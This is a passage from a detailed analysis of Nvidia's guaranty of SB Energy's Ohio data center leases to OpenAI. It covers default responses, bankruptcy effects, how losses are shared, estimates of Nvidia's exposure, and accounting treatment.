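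This is plausible if OpenAI fails for reasons of its own. For example, a lab that had taken its customers might well want the buildings. It is much less plausible in a general downturn, when most of the candidates on Huang's list would be cutting back too. The promise to use only Nvidia's hardware at the site, if it still applied, would also rule out tenants that wanted other chips.

The landlord would look for a new tenant, and its incentives differ slightly from Nvidia's. If the guarantee covers any shortfall, a higher rent that is still below the guaranteed value mostly benefits Nvidia, by reducing what it owes. This is probably why the contract requires "commercially reasonable efforts", a common legal standard that is met by a genuine attempt, even if it fails. The redacted terms may also give Nvidia a say over the rent or the choice of tenant.

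A new tenant would not necessarily end the guarantee. The guarantee ends if a replacement tenant reaches a certain credit rating, and that rule would serve little purpose if every reletting ended the guarantee. Nvidia might therefore remain guarantor for a new tenant with a lower rating, even if the rent were high enough that Nvidia owed nothing at the time, though the public text does not settle this.

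#### Selling the building

A sale would give Nvidia a fixed amount of cash on a known date, whereas the value of a replacement lease would depend on a tenant that might also default. Nvidia might prefer a sale if a large technology company wanted to own the building, or if Nvidia expected prices to fall further.

But few buyers can afford a building that costs billions of dollars, and those that can would know why it was for sale. Nvidia can make the landlord "market" the building, but that doesn't oblige the landlord to sell it. Presumably the redacted terms set a deadline or a minimum price. Otherwise the landlord could turn down every offer, or sell to the only bidder at a price that leaves Nvidia with a large shortfall.

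The landlord may tell a possible buyer that the guaranty exists, but it needs Nvidia's written consent to disclose the terms.

#### Letting the lease end

Nvidia can allow the landlord to end the lease. The contract calls this the "rejection option", a term also used in bankruptcy law, which lets a bankrupt company reject its leases. This may be the quickest way out. It would suit Nvidia best late in the term, when the guaranteed value should be low, or if nobody wanted the building and the running costs were high.

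If OpenAI stopped paying early in the lease term, it could be very expensive for Nvidia. Nvidia's August 17 securities filing, quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), described the payment as generally equal to the shortfall after "amounts recovered through a replacement lease or sale". If the lease ended with no replacement and no sale, the shortfall could be the full guaranteed value, and the landlord would still have the building. Nvidia is unlikely to have agreed to that, so the undisclosed terms probably give it credit for the building's remaining value or for what the landlord later earns from it.

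#### Postponing the choice

Nvidia can delay its decision for up to a year after the verification period ends, and it can switch to any of the other four responses at any time during that year. The delay would give Nvidia time to look for its own tenant or wait for the market to improve. OpenAI might also find new money and resume paying. If Nvidia does have to pay later, the payment should be calculated from a lower guaranteed value.

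In return, Nvidia has to pay certain costs during the postponement. Nvidia redacted the list, but a separate clause that limits its responsibility for project agreement costs makes an exception for postponement. The payments therefore probably cover the rent and power bills, or a large part of them. Postponing is worthwhile only if Nvidia expects to save more by waiting than it spends on a building that may be idle.

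The parties almost certainly meant that no covered loss amount falls due during a postponement. One sentence in the contract could be read to mean that Nvidia never owes such an amount once it has postponed, but that makes little sense, since Nvidia could then escape the guarantee by postponing for a day.

### The landlord's possible choice

The list of responses gives the choice to Nvidia alone, but the subsection on reletting begins, "If Guarantor or Landlord elects the Relet Option". The subsections on selling the building and letting the lease end mention only Nvidia.

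The landlord's choice may apply when Nvidia misses its deadline. The public text does not otherwise show what happens if Nvidia never chooses, and reletting would be a sensible default because it keeps the building in use. The choice could also apply after Nvidia has let the lease end or after a sale has failed, or the words could be left over from an earlier draft. The clause that lists the five responses also appears to contain a drafting error, because it is subject to its own "last sentence" but has only one sentence in the filed version.

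Whether the landlord can relet the building if Nvidia does not act matters most to lenders. If it can, Nvidia could delay reletting but not block it. Otherwise, the landlord may have to go to court to find out what it can do with the building.

### Why the press account is too simple

The Next Web described a fixed order in which SB Energy must try to lease the site to another tenant at the same price, then try to sell it if that fails, and Nvidia pays the shortfall only after that. But the same article correctly reported that Nvidia chooses among five responses, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed order.

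Under the contract, Nvidia can have the building marketed for sale without anyone trying to relet it first. The August 17 filing likewise refers to a replacement lease "or" a sale. Nvidia can also take over the lease, in which case the landlord neither relets nor sells. The readable text of the contract does not require a replacement tenant to pay the same price as OpenAI.

Nvidia redacted the detailed terms for reletting, which could include a target rent or a duty to try a sale if no tenant can be found. The article may describe one possible route accurately, but it wrongly presents that route as the only one.

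The difference affects how a lender should plan. In the press account, Nvidia pays only after SB Energy has done everything it can to recover the money. Under the contract, Nvidia gets involved as soon as the tenant defaults, starts paying some costs during the verification period, and decides what happens to the building. The landlord therefore gets some money earlier than the press account implies, but has less control.

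### If the building is not finished

Nvidia does not owe a covered loss amount until the building is "ready for service", which under the contract means finished and usable. If OpenAI failed before then, the landlord would first have to complete the building. The contract applies this test as though the lease were still in effect and Nvidia were the tenant, so the landlord could still qualify for payment after OpenAI was no longer the tenant.

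Nvidia can dispute that the building is ready, and it has a reason to look for faults because it may have to pay once the building passes. The landlord can challenge Nvidia's view, but Nvidia redacted the terms for what happens next. An independent engineer would be a natural judge. Without one, an argument about cooling equipment could delay a payment of billions of dollars.

Once the building passes, Nvidia may choose any of the five responses before it pays. If OpenAI defaulted during construction, Nvidia could therefore wait until the data center was finished and assess the market before deciding what to do with it.

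It is unclear when this condition would matter, because the guaranty generally takes effect only when the lease begins. If leases began only after buildings were finished, the condition would add little. But a lease may be able to begin before every part of the test has been met, or the redacted exception to the guaranty's start date might bring the guaranty into force during construction.

The contract also defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment", where RFS stands for ready for service. Nvidia redacted how to calculate it, and the term appears nowhere else in the public text. Nvidia could owe this payment if a lease ends before the building is finished, or the tenant could owe it to the landlord. Nvidia owes no covered loss amount on an unfinished building, but it may owe this payment.

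### Pursuing the tenant parent and the insurer

While the landlord enforces the guaranty against Nvidia, it must also try to recover money from OpenAI's side by pursuing the tenant's parent company and claiming on the tenant's insurance for business interruption and lost rent. It must do this in good faith, notify Nvidia when it starts, and keep Nvidia informed.

The landlord has to pursue these claims at the same time but does not have to finish them first. This is a significant protection, because a claim against a failed company can take years. The landlord also needs to use only "commercially reasonable" remedies against the tenant parent, so it probably does not have to pay for a hopeless lawsuit.

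The insurance may not help much, because policies of this kind usually pay when something like a fire interrupts the business, not when a tenant runs out of money. It would help more if damage to the building had caused the default.

This duty applies only while Nvidia is up to date on certain payments, whose details it redacted. If Nvidia falls behind, the landlord can enforce the guaranty without pursuing anyone else.

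### Payment and release

Nvidia must pay the covered loss amount in immediately available funds once the relevant periods end. The readable text does not show whether Nvidia pays when a replacement lease is signed, when the new tenant moves in, or on some other date. The timing matters to a landlord that has to make loan payments in the meantime.

If Nvidia does not pay, the landlord must send a written notice and wait for a further period, whose length is also redacted, before it can sue. The losing side must pay the winner's reasonable legal costs, which slightly discourages weak claims and defenses.

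Once Nvidia has paid the covered loss amount and any outstanding project agreement costs in full, the landlord releases it from all further liability under the guaranty, the lease, and the power and transmission agreements. The landlord must sign any release documents Nvidia reasonably requests. The release covers only Nvidia, so the landlord keeps any claims against the tenant that arose before the payment.

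If the landlord later collects money on the claims it had to pursue against the tenant parent or the insurer, it must give that money to Nvidia so that the landlord doesn't recover the same loss twice. Nvidia can also seek repayment from the tenant and the tenant parent, but its claims rank behind the landlord's.

Nothing in the readable text gives Nvidia the building in return for its payment. The landlord would still own the building unless it had sold it. The landlord can sell a building together with its lease and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, if it notifies Nvidia first and the buyer gives up any claim to them. Nvidia might then be paying a company that no longer owned the building.

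### An imagined default on one building

Suppose a building passes the ready-for-service test and opens in 2029, and the tenant misses a rent payment on March 1, 2032. (The dates and periods are invented because Nvidia redacted the real ones.) The landlord notifies the tenant and Nvidia the same day. Nvidia could pay the rent, but it doubts that OpenAI will recover and decides not to. The time to cure runs out on April 1, and the missed payment becomes a monetary default.

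The landlord can now end the lease and wants to. On April 5 it sends Nvidia a default trigger notice but leaves the lease in place. Nvidia has until June 5 to check the claim and pays certain bills in the meantime. The landlord starts pursuing the tenant's parent company and files a claim with the tenant's insurer, which refuses to pay because the building is undamaged.

On June 1, Nvidia postpones its choice. It keeps paying the required costs through the summer while it talks to its other customers. In October a cloud company shows interest in the building, and Nvidia tells the landlord to relet it. The cloud company signs a lease in January 2033 at a lower rent than OpenAI's.

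The parties then apply the formula to the guaranteed value in force at that time and the value of the new lease. Nvidia pays the resulting shortfall and the outstanding bills, and the landlord releases Nvidia from the guaranty on that building.

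## Who bears the loss if OpenAI cannot pay

If OpenAI cannot pay for a finished building, its deposit and the landlord's reserve cover the first unpaid bills. A new tenant or buyer then covers as much of the guaranteed value as the market allows. Nvidia pays the rest up to its cap, and SB Energy and its lenders bear any remaining loss. If the building is unfinished, SB Energy and its lenders bear most of what they cannot recover from OpenAI. Nvidia can demand repayment from OpenAI, but bankruptcy law could sharply reduce that claim.

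### The money that comes before Nvidia's

If OpenAI defaults, rent and power bills will still come due, and the building may be worth less than its guaranteed minimum value. Different funds cover the unpaid bills and the shortfall in value.

| Source | Who provides the money | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security deposit | OpenAI | Pays project agreement costs |
| Debt service reserve | Probably SB Energy's companies | Pays project agreement costs |
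| Tenant's insurance | The insurer | Lowers Nvidia's cap |
| Tenant parent's guarantee | OpenAI's group | Lowers Nvidia's cap |
| New lease or sale | The next tenant or owner | Reduces the shortfall in value |

The landlord may use the deposit only after a trigger event, and only to pay project agreement costs. A large deposit would delay Nvidia's payments toward those costs but would not reduce the shortfall in value. The deposit's size is in the unpublished lease.

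A debt service reserve is money that a borrower sets aside to keep paying its lenders if its income stops, often enough to cover about six months of payments. The landlord must empty this account before Nvidia helps with the bills, even though the account is there to protect the lenders. This makes some sense because the bills very likely include rent, which the landlord would use to pay its lenders anyway.

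When the landlord's loss exceeds Nvidia's cap, money recovered from the tenant's parent or the insurer benefits only Nvidia, unless the redacted terms change this. Suppose the shortfall is $12 billion, the cap is $10 billion, and the parent pays $1 billion. That payment lowers Nvidia's cap to $9 billion, so the landlord collects $10 billion in total and loses $2 billion, the same as if the parent had paid nothing. If the parent pays after Nvidia does, the landlord must hand the $1 billion to Nvidia and still loses $2 billion.

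The new lease or sale is therefore the only large source of money that would be used before Nvidia's. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall up to its cap. It cannot transfer this obligation to another company without the landlord's consent, which the landlord can refuse for any reason.

### SB Energy and its lenders

The landlord bears any losses above the cap and any that the redacted formula leaves out, which might include the cost of refitting a building for a new tenant. The landlord also bears the risk that the replacement tenant defaults, because Nvidia has no further obligation once it has paid.

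Within SB Energy's companies, the owners lose money before the lenders do. Suppose a building cost $9 billion, with $7 billion from lenders and $2 billion from the owners. If the landlord lost $1.5 billion after Nvidia's payment, the owners would bear all of it. If it lost $3 billion, the owners would lose their $2 billion and the lenders would lose $1 billion.

SB Energy could not absorb a large loss. At the end of September, it had $997 million of unrestricted cash and $4.6 billion of gross debt, of which $1.2 billion was due within a year, according to Quartr. It plans to spend about $176 billion on capital projects over roughly six years. Each landlord is a separate company, and project lenders usually have a claim only on the company that borrowed from them. If SB Energy's loans work this way, it could give up a badly damaged building and leave the lenders to recover what they can.

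The campus had no publicly known construction loan by the end of November. SB Energy also has yet to raise much of the equity. It filed on September 1 to sell up to $5 billion of shares, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files for an estimated $5 billion* (2026). The listing might slip to December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

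Nvidia's investment in SB Energy depends partly on the same listing. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on SB Energy's November filing, permit records and satellite images, found that Nvidia had prepaid $1.5 billion for shares at 90% of the eventual offer price. Nvidia also agreed to buy another $1.5 billion at the full price, but the agreement lapses if the purchase has not closed by May 15, 2027. Nvidia would probably lose money on these shares too if OpenAI failed.

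The lenders will have to provide far more than SB Energy has borrowed before. Its largest project financing as of May was $999 million of notes for an Austin data center with 50 megawatts for computers, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised it. If SB Energy borrowed as much per megawatt in Ohio, it would need about $9.4 billion of debt for an average guaranteed phase and about $85 billion for all nine. The Austin notes were high-yield, which means investors considered them riskier than investment-grade debt.

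李 reported that SB Energy's draft prospectus says its ability to finance the Ohio campus depends to a large extent on Nvidia's guarantee, and that its business depends materially on OpenAI. Universal Asset Owners expected lenders to judge the debt mainly by that guarantee, and warned that the debt would then depend on how well the chip business does. This is a fair description if the building is finished and the loan is smaller than the guaranteed value. A lender to an unfinished building, or one who lends more than the guarantee's cap, also has to judge SB Energy and the market for data centers.

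Two terms in the contract help the landlord's lenders. When the landlord finances a building, Nvidia must confirm in writing within ten business days that the guaranty is still in force and list any changes to it. The landlord can also transfer the whole guaranty to a company that takes over its side of the lease, which should help a lender that seizes the building. The public text does not expressly address pledging Nvidia's payments as collateral.

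Local public bodies could also lose some money. In a draft agreement of November 18, Pike County (2026) proposed that schools and other local services receive about $5.4 million a year for 15 years for each operational building, mostly in place of property tax. If an empty building does not count as operational, those payments would stop while it had no tenant. Another $120 million would be due between signing and September 2029 whether or not any building was running.

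### If a building is never finished

Construction risk is the largest gap in Nvidia's guarantee, because Nvidia owes no covered loss amount on an unfinished building. Cape Fear Advisors reported that satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations.

Power may be harder to deliver than the buildings. SoftBank's affiliate is to operate about 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants for an entity owned jointly by the US Department of Commerce and an arm of a Japanese state bank. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy disclosed that it had no agreement, not even a nonbinding one, with any government body on funding or building the plants. One 1.77-gigawatt plant had reached the hearing stage at Ohio's siting board. A second, 5-gigawatt plant was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November, and nobody had applied to build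 the gas pipeline, though the new transmission line was further along. SoftBank also took a $3.7 billion charge in November to pull back from reservations for power equipment, although SB Energy said it had access to the turbines it needed.

The buildings also needed federal approval. SB Energy asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers individual permit for the private land, according to its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center*.

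SB Energy could lose its tenant because of delays even if OpenAI is financially sound. Cape Fear Advisors found in SB Energy's filing that OpenAI can terminate the leases if certain milestones slip. If the power arrived too late and OpenAI terminated a lease for that reason, Nvidia's guaranty would end with it. It is reasonable that Nvidia did not agree to cover this loss, since SB Energy would have caused it or at least been responsible for preventing it. But this means a construction lender cannot rely on the guaranty if the gas turbines arrive late.

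If OpenAI failed during construction, lenders could stop and sell an unfinished data center, or lend more money to finish a building without a tenant in the hope of qualifying for Nvidia's payment. Finishing would make sense if the building were nearly complete and the guaranty would apply, but much less sense if only the foundations existed.

The split of losses before completion is not fully public because Nvidia redacted what goes into the "Pre-RFS Termination Payment". The payment might cover the landlord's spending so far plus the cost of canceling contracts. If Nvidia owes it, lenders have some protection during construction, but a payment owed by the tenant would be worth little if the tenant became insolvent.

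Construction lenders often ask a developer's parent to promise to finish the project. Cape Fear Advisors noted that SB Energy already relies on a parent's completion guarantee for another project due within a year. Lenders to the Ohio project may well ask SoftBank for a similar guarantee.

### What OpenAI's promise to repay is worth

OpenAI agreed to reimburse Nvidia for "any and all amounts actually paid", according to Nvidia's August 17 filing. State of AI called this a loop because OpenAI would owe the money only when Nvidia could not collect it.

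This is mostly true of a liquidation, in which a company closes and sells what it owns. But a missed payment is also enough to cause a default, and companies miss payments for other reasons. If Nvidia covered the rent during a temporary cash shortage, it could collect from OpenAI afterward, and the promise might be worth its full amount. (If OpenAI went bankrupt within 90 days of repaying Nvidia, though, the court might make Nvidia return the money so that other creditors could share it.)

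OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia is also valuable if OpenAI can pay but wants to leave the lease, a case State of AI's argument doesn't cover. Suppose OpenAI has more computing capacity than it needs and stops paying for one building. Without the promise, it might hope to leave part of the cost with Nvidia. Because it must repay whatever Nvidia pays, walking away saves it much less.

OpenAI could be unable to pay all its debts and still own valuable models and a large subscription business. In a restructuring, its creditors might then receive part of what they were owed, perhaps in shares of the reorganized company. The form of guaranty mentions no collateral for OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia, so Nvidia would probably rank with the unsecured creditors. If Nvidia had paid $10 billion and those creditors received 30 cents on the dollar, it would get $3 billion back.

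Some of OpenAI's assets would lose value if it defaulted. 李 reported that OpenAI received warrants (rights to acquire shares) in its landlord, SB Energy, in return for becoming a tenant, and that they were worth about $5.5 billion at the end of June. The warrants vest in stages as SB Energy reaches certain market values after listing. If OpenAI stopped paying rent on SB Energy's largest leases, the warrants would be a poor source of money for repaying Nvidia.

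Nvidia also gave up the right of subrogation, which usually lets a guarantor that pays a debt take over the creditor's rights, including any claim on collateral. Under the contract, the guarantor "shall not be subrogated" to the landlord's rights and must look "solely" to the tenant and the tenant parent for repayment.

The same clause "postpones" any subrogation claim, which would be unnecessary if Nvidia had no such claim. If Nvidia collects money on such a claim before the landlord has received the full covered loss amount, it must pass that money to the landlord. The landlord must pass later recoveries on to Nvidia, which gives Nvidia some of the benefit of subrogation but no control over the claims.

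It is unclear which OpenAI company promised to reimburse Nvidia. If it was OpenAI Group PBC, Nvidia could collect from the main business even if a small subsidiary holding the lease had failed. If only the tenant made the promise, it could be nearly worthless.

### How bankruptcy would affect the lease

Section 362 of the US Bankruptcy Code automatically stops most creditors from collecting from a company that files for bankruptcy. If the tenant filed, the landlord could not sue it for overdue rent or end the lease without the court's permission. This stay normally protects only the company that filed, so it would not prevent a claim on Nvidia. If the tenant's parent had also filed, the landlord might have to do little more than submit a claim to the court to meet its duty to pursue the parent.

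A cash deposit could cause a delay, because the landlord would generally need the court's permission to use it for rent owed from before the bankruptcy filing. If the deposit were a bank letter of credit instead, the landlord could usually draw on it immediately. A frozen deposit might also delay Nvidia's payments toward the bills, but the public text does not address that case.

Section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code overrides lease clauses that let a landlord end a lease because the tenant is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. This appears to put SB Energy at risk, because a trigger event requires the landlord to have the right to end the lease, and Nvidia could argue that bankruptcy had removed that right.

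The wording favors the landlord, however. The test is whether the landlord has the right "pursuant to the terms of the Lease", and a clause can remain in a lease even while bankruptcy law prevents anyone from using it. The landlord also does not have to send a termination notice, which the stay would probably prohibit. A court would have good reason to agree with the landlord, since a guarantee against insolvency would be little use if bankruptcy canceled it. If any rent was overdue, that would be a safer basis for the claim.

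A bankrupt tenant can keep a lease or reject it. For a commercial building, it normally has 120 days to decide. The court can extend that by 90 days, and any longer extension needs the landlord's consent. While it decides, the tenant must generally keep paying rent that falls due after the filing, although the court can delay some payments for up to 60 days. A bankrupt OpenAI might therefore pay for its Ohio buildings for as long as seven months before giving any of them up.

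To keep a lease, the tenant has to make up missed payments and show that it can meet future ones. It can also transfer the lease to another company, often even if the lease forbids this, as long as the new tenant can meet its terms. If market rents had risen, OpenAI's creditors could profit from the sale of its cheaper lease.

This choice works against Nvidia. OpenAI would try to keep or sell the leases priced below market rent and reject those priced above it. It cannot keep only the good parts of a single lease, but it signed 17 leases for the campus and could treat them separately unless the contracts or a court tied them together. The landlord would then get back the buildings most likely to have a shortfall.

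Rejecting the lease in bankruptcy counts as a breach. It should not end Nvidia's guarantee, because a tenant that breaches a lease has not terminated it "in accordance with the terms thereof". But rejection would require OpenAI to hand over the building and could complicate Nvidia's option to take over the lease. Before rejection, Nvidia would need a court-approved transfer, because the lease belongs to the bankrupt company. After rejection, Nvidia might need a new lease from the landlord, which the option's redacted terms may provide.

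Lease guarantees commonly include a clause that the tenant's bankruptcy does not reduce what the guarantor owes. The public text has no such clause, but there may be one in the list of defenses that Nvidia agreed to waive, almost all of which Nvidia redacted.

### How bankruptcy limits the claims

Section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code limits the damages a landlord can claim when a bankrupt tenant's real estate lease ends early. The limit is the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, but no more than three years' rent. The landlord can also claim rent that was already overdue.

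Suppose a tenant goes bankrupt with 16 years left on a lease at $1 billion a year. The landlord's claim for the lost lease is limited to 15 percent of the remaining term, which is 2.4 years or $2.4 billion, even if nobody else ever rents the building. The landlord may receive only a fraction of that amount, because the bankrupt company cannot pay every creditor in full. Courts have mostly applied the same limit when a company that guaranteed a lease goes bankrupt, so a guarantee from the tenant's parent would not avoid the limit if the parent also went bankrupt. The landlord might argue that charges for electricity or services are not rent and so fall outside the limit.

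The limit on a landlord's claim in bankruptcy is a large part of why Nvidia's guarantee is valuable to lenders. The limit protects the bankrupt company's other creditors and does not normally reduce what a solvent guarantor owes. Nvidia could therefore owe the full covered loss, up to its cap, even if the landlord's claim against OpenAI were much smaller.

Nvidia may not be able to recover that difference from OpenAI. Under Section 502(e), a guarantor cannot claim reimbursement for any part of the creditor's claim that the court has disallowed. If Nvidia paid $6 billion on the lease in the example, its claim might shrink to $2.4 billion or less. If creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would then recover at most $480 million instead of $1.2 billion.

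Nvidia could argue that the rule does not apply to it. The rule covers a company that is "liable with" the debtor on the same claim, and Nvidia could say that it guaranteed the value of a building while OpenAI owed rent. It could also point to OpenAI's separate promise to repay every amount Nvidia pays. A court might not accept the distinction between the building's value and rent, because the landlord's loss comes from the broken lease either way. The text of the reimbursement agreement would help resolve this, but it is not public.

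Timing could also hurt Nvidia. Under the same section, a court must disallow a guarantor's claim for reimbursement while it is still contingent, which here means before Nvidia has paid. If Nvidia postponed its choice for a year and the landlord then spent another year looking for a tenant, the court might rule on the claim before Nvidia had paid. Nvidia could ask the court to reconsider once it had paid, but other creditors might already have received much of the money. This risk gives Nvidia a reason to settle its obligation sooner, although waiting could reduce the guaranteed value.

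### Whether anyone else would take the site

Nvidia's case that other customers could take over the Ohio capacity rests largely on its common software platform, CUDA. Nvidia says CUDA lets many customers run their work on the same chips, so the computers stay useful and easy to rent. This argument is stronger for the computers than for the buildings, but the guarantee doesn't cover the computers, and their owner might remove them.

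The site's main advantage is its electricity supply, because the old uranium plant left spare capacity on nearby transmission lines. According to Latitude Media, SB Energy warned investors that long waits for power equipment and growing opposition to data centers could limit its expansion. Both problems would also make it harder for others to build, which would make a finished campus with power more valuable.

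State of AI objected that OpenAI's failure would weaken demand for the site. It also pointed out that no purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts has ever needed a replacement tenant, so there is no earlier deal to base a price estimate on. Vacancy rates for ordinary data centers are not enough to estimate one either, because many of those buildings house several smaller customers.

The little evidence on large sites is mixed. Elon Musk wrote in late November that rental prices for large, connected blocks of computing were rising while prices for small amounts were falling, Cape Fear Advisors reported. Musk's companies own large clusters, so he is informed but hardly neutral, and he was describing rented computers in a strong market. However, SB Energy's planned 900-megawatt data center in Scurry County, Texas, had no committed tenant in August, according to 李. That site is about the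 size of two average guaranteed phases in Ohio, but it was only a plan, and a company looking for space quickly would prefer a finished building.

Scale is the main reason to take the objection seriously. A company might well want one 470-megawatt building that already has power, but filling nine at once would be much harder. If OpenAI collapsed around 2031, the landlords of many other sites it uses could also be looking for tenants, and they would all have to compete on rent.

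If OpenAI could not pay, the landlord could probably find another user for the site in most circumstances. Nvidia's loss depends on whether that user pays enough to match the guaranteed minimum value. Even a rival that had won OpenAI's customers and needed the space would have little reason to offer OpenAI's old rent, because the landlord would have few alternatives.

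## How much Nvidia could owe

If OpenAI defaulted on all nine guaranteed buildings, Nvidia would probably owe tens of billions of dollars, but well under $105 billion. Under illustrative assumptions, a default five years after the buildings open would cost Nvidia between $15.75 billion and $63 billion, depending mostly on how much the landlords recover from new tenants or buyers. At its current size, Nvidia could pay any amount in that range from a few months of cash flow. Paying would be harder in a slump that also hurt its chip sales, which is when it would most likely have to pay.

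### A simplified rule

Nvidia withheld the schedule of guaranteed values and redacted the payment formula, so an estimate has to use a simpler rule. For each building:

Covered loss amount = guaranteed minimum value − recoveries, but never below zero or above the liability cap

Only the zero minimum comes directly from the readable part of the formula. The examples assume that the nine phases are equal, at $11.67 billion each, that each building's cap equals its guaranteed minimum value, and that this value falls in a straight line to zero over 20 years. They leave out the rent and power bills that Nvidia might have to cover after a default. The real schedule could differ on any of these points.

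### A default after five years

If all nine buildings open on the same day and OpenAI stops paying for all of them five years later, a quarter of the lease term will have passed. The guaranteed value will therefore have fallen by a quarter, from $105 billion to $78.75 billion. The table also shows what Nvidia would owe if the value instead fell like the balance of a 20-year mortgage at 6% interest, which would leave about $88.9 billion guaranteed.

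| Recovered, as a share of guaranteed value | Nvidia's bill, straight-line decline | Nvidia's bill, mortgage-like decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $15.75 billion | $17.8 billion |
| 50% | $39.4 billion | $44.5 billion |
| 20% | $63.0 billion | $71.1 billion |

The amount Nvidia would owe depends less here on the shape of the undisclosed schedule than on the recovery. Switching to the mortgage-like decline increases the amount by 13%, while cutting the recovery from 80% to 20% quadruples it.

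As a rough guess, a 50% recovery would mean that a new tenant pays about half of OpenAI's rent for the rest of the term. This assumes that the guaranteed value follows the value of the remaining rent. SB Energy's forecast of its contract revenue implies payments of about $208 billion over 20 years for the guaranteed buildings, or $10.4 billion a year. At a discount rate of 7% to 8%, those payments would be worth $102 billion to $110 billion when the leases begin. That is close to Nvidia's cap, though this may be a coincidence.

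Whether Nvidia owes anything could depend on the discount rate, which it redacted. For example, suppose one building has $8.75 billion still guaranteed after five years, and a new tenant will pay $1 billion a year for the remaining 15 years. At a discount rate of 6%, the new lease is worth $9.7 billion and Nvidia would owe nothing. At 10%, it is worth $7.6 billion and Nvidia would owe about $1.1 billion. Across nine such buildings, the difference in what Nvidia would owe is about $10 billion.

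Using an average recovery can also understate Nvidia's bill, because each building has its own guaranty. Suppose the landlords recover 110% of the guaranteed value on five buildings and 50% on the other four. The average is 83%, which would put the bill at $13.1 billion. But at least in the readable text, Nvidia gets no credit for the surplus on the first five buildings, so it would owe half the guaranteed value on the other four, or $17.5 billion.

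The unpaid bills could add significantly to Nvidia's total cost. If Nvidia postponed its choice for a year on all nine buildings and had to cover the full rent, it would spend about $10.4 billion, while the guaranteed value in the straight-line example would fall by only $5.25 billion.

### An earlier default

If OpenAI failed soon after the first buildings opened, Nvidia's exposure would be much smaller. If two equal phases were open and their value had not yet declined, the guarantee would cover $23.3 billion. If half of that were recovered, Nvidia would owe $11.7 billion. It would owe no covered loss amount on the seven unfinished buildings, although it might owe the redacted payment for leases that end before completion.

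The two-phase example may slightly overstate the early exposure. If the parties split the cap in proportion to capacity, the first 800 megawatts would account for about $19.8 billion.

A default by OpenAI would cost Nvidia the most around 2030, just after the last buildings open. If the three phases opened at the start of 2028, 2029 and 2030, Nvidia would be guaranteeing about $99.75 billion in early 2030. A default then, with a 20% recovery, would cost it about $80 billion.

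### From the maximum to an expected loss

All of these bills assume that OpenAI defaults. The guarantee's average cost to Nvidia, or expected loss, is the sum of each possible bill multiplied by its probability. If the only risk were a 10% chance of default after five years, with a 50% recovery, the expected loss would be $3.9 billion.

OpenAI could default in any year, so a better estimate uses an annual probability. This estimate again assumes that all nine buildings open together, that the value falls in a straight line and that the landlords recover half. If OpenAI has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, Nvidia's expected loss over the 20 years is about $4.9 billion, and if the chance is 4%, the expected loss is about $16.6 billion. These figures are not discounted for the time before Nvidia would pay. Companies rated below investment grade have defaulted at a rate of roughly 4% a year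 over the past few decades, but it is hard to know whether OpenAI is safer or riskier than the average one.

The expected cost of $4.9 billion is an average, and Nvidia's actual cost will almost certainly be different. If OpenAI has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, there is about an 82% chance that it never defaults during the 20 years and Nvidia pays nothing. A default in the early years could cost Nvidia far more than $4.9 billion.

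The early termination rule lowers the expected loss somewhat, but Nvidia stays exposed for as long as OpenAI's credit is weak. A default rate for companies with average credit could therefore be too low.

The estimate is hard mainly because defaults and low recoveries would tend to happen together. Suppose that after five years OpenAI has an 8% chance of failing for reasons of its own, with an 80% recovery, and a 5% chance of failing in a general AI slump, with a 20% recovery. The expected loss is $4.4 billion, and more than 70% of it comes from the slump. Assuming an 80% recovery in both cases would reduce the estimate to $2 billion.

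Both estimates of the expected loss are modest compared with the $150 billion to $200 billion in sales that Nvidia expects from the first generation of systems at the site. The higher estimate, $16.6 billion, is equivalent to a discount of 8% to 11% on those sales, and the lower estimate, $4.9 billion, is equivalent to a discount of about 3%.

### Why Nvidia does not report a $105 billion liability

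The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* correctly calls the $105 billion a cap, which is the most Nvidia could owe under the guarantee. Counting the full amount as a liability would more than double Nvidia's total liabilities, which were $91.3 billion on July 26, even though Nvidia may never pay anything.

Under ASC 460, the US accounting standard for guarantees, a company generally records a liability for the fair value of a new guarantee, which is roughly what an independent party would charge to make the same promise. It may also have to set aside an allowance for expected credit losses. In the notes to its accounts, it must disclose the maximum it could have to pay, without discounting the amount or subtracting what it might recover from others. The $105 billion is this maximum. If the expected losses above are roughly right, the fair value would be in the billions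 or low tens of billions, including a premium for taking the risk.

Some guarantees instead count as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether someone else pays their debts. A company records a derivative at fair value, updates that value every quarter, and includes the changes in its profit. Nvidia treats its earlier guarantees for smaller cloud companies this way. It reported a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion on those guarantees in July, but described their fair values as "not significant".

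It is unclear which accounting treatment applies to the Ohio guarantee. In its August report, Nvidia cited its note on derivatives for the earlier guarantees but not for the Ohio ones. ASC 815, the derivatives standard, exempts ordinary financial guarantees, which only reimburse a creditor for missed payments. The Ohio guarantee also depends on the value of a building, so it may not fit that exemption, though others might apply. The treatment affects how soon investors would see trouble. If the guarantee is a derivative, a fall in OpenAI's creditworthiness should reduce Nvidia's reported profit in the same quarter. An allowance for expected losses should also grow, but it depends more on Nvidia's own estimates.

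Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees in August, so its July balance sheet could not include a liability for them. Nvidia disclosed them in the notes as a later event. The guarantees' later start dates might delay some of the accounting until 2028.

The guarantee could also reduce the revenue Nvidia reports. When a company issues a guarantee as part of a sale, accounting rules generally require it to treat some of the sale price as payment for the guarantee. If that applied here, Nvidia would report slightly less revenue from the chips it sells for the campus. But the guarantee isn't closely tied to any particular sale, because Nvidia may sell those chips through other companies, and it directly received exclusivity at the site in return for the guarantee.

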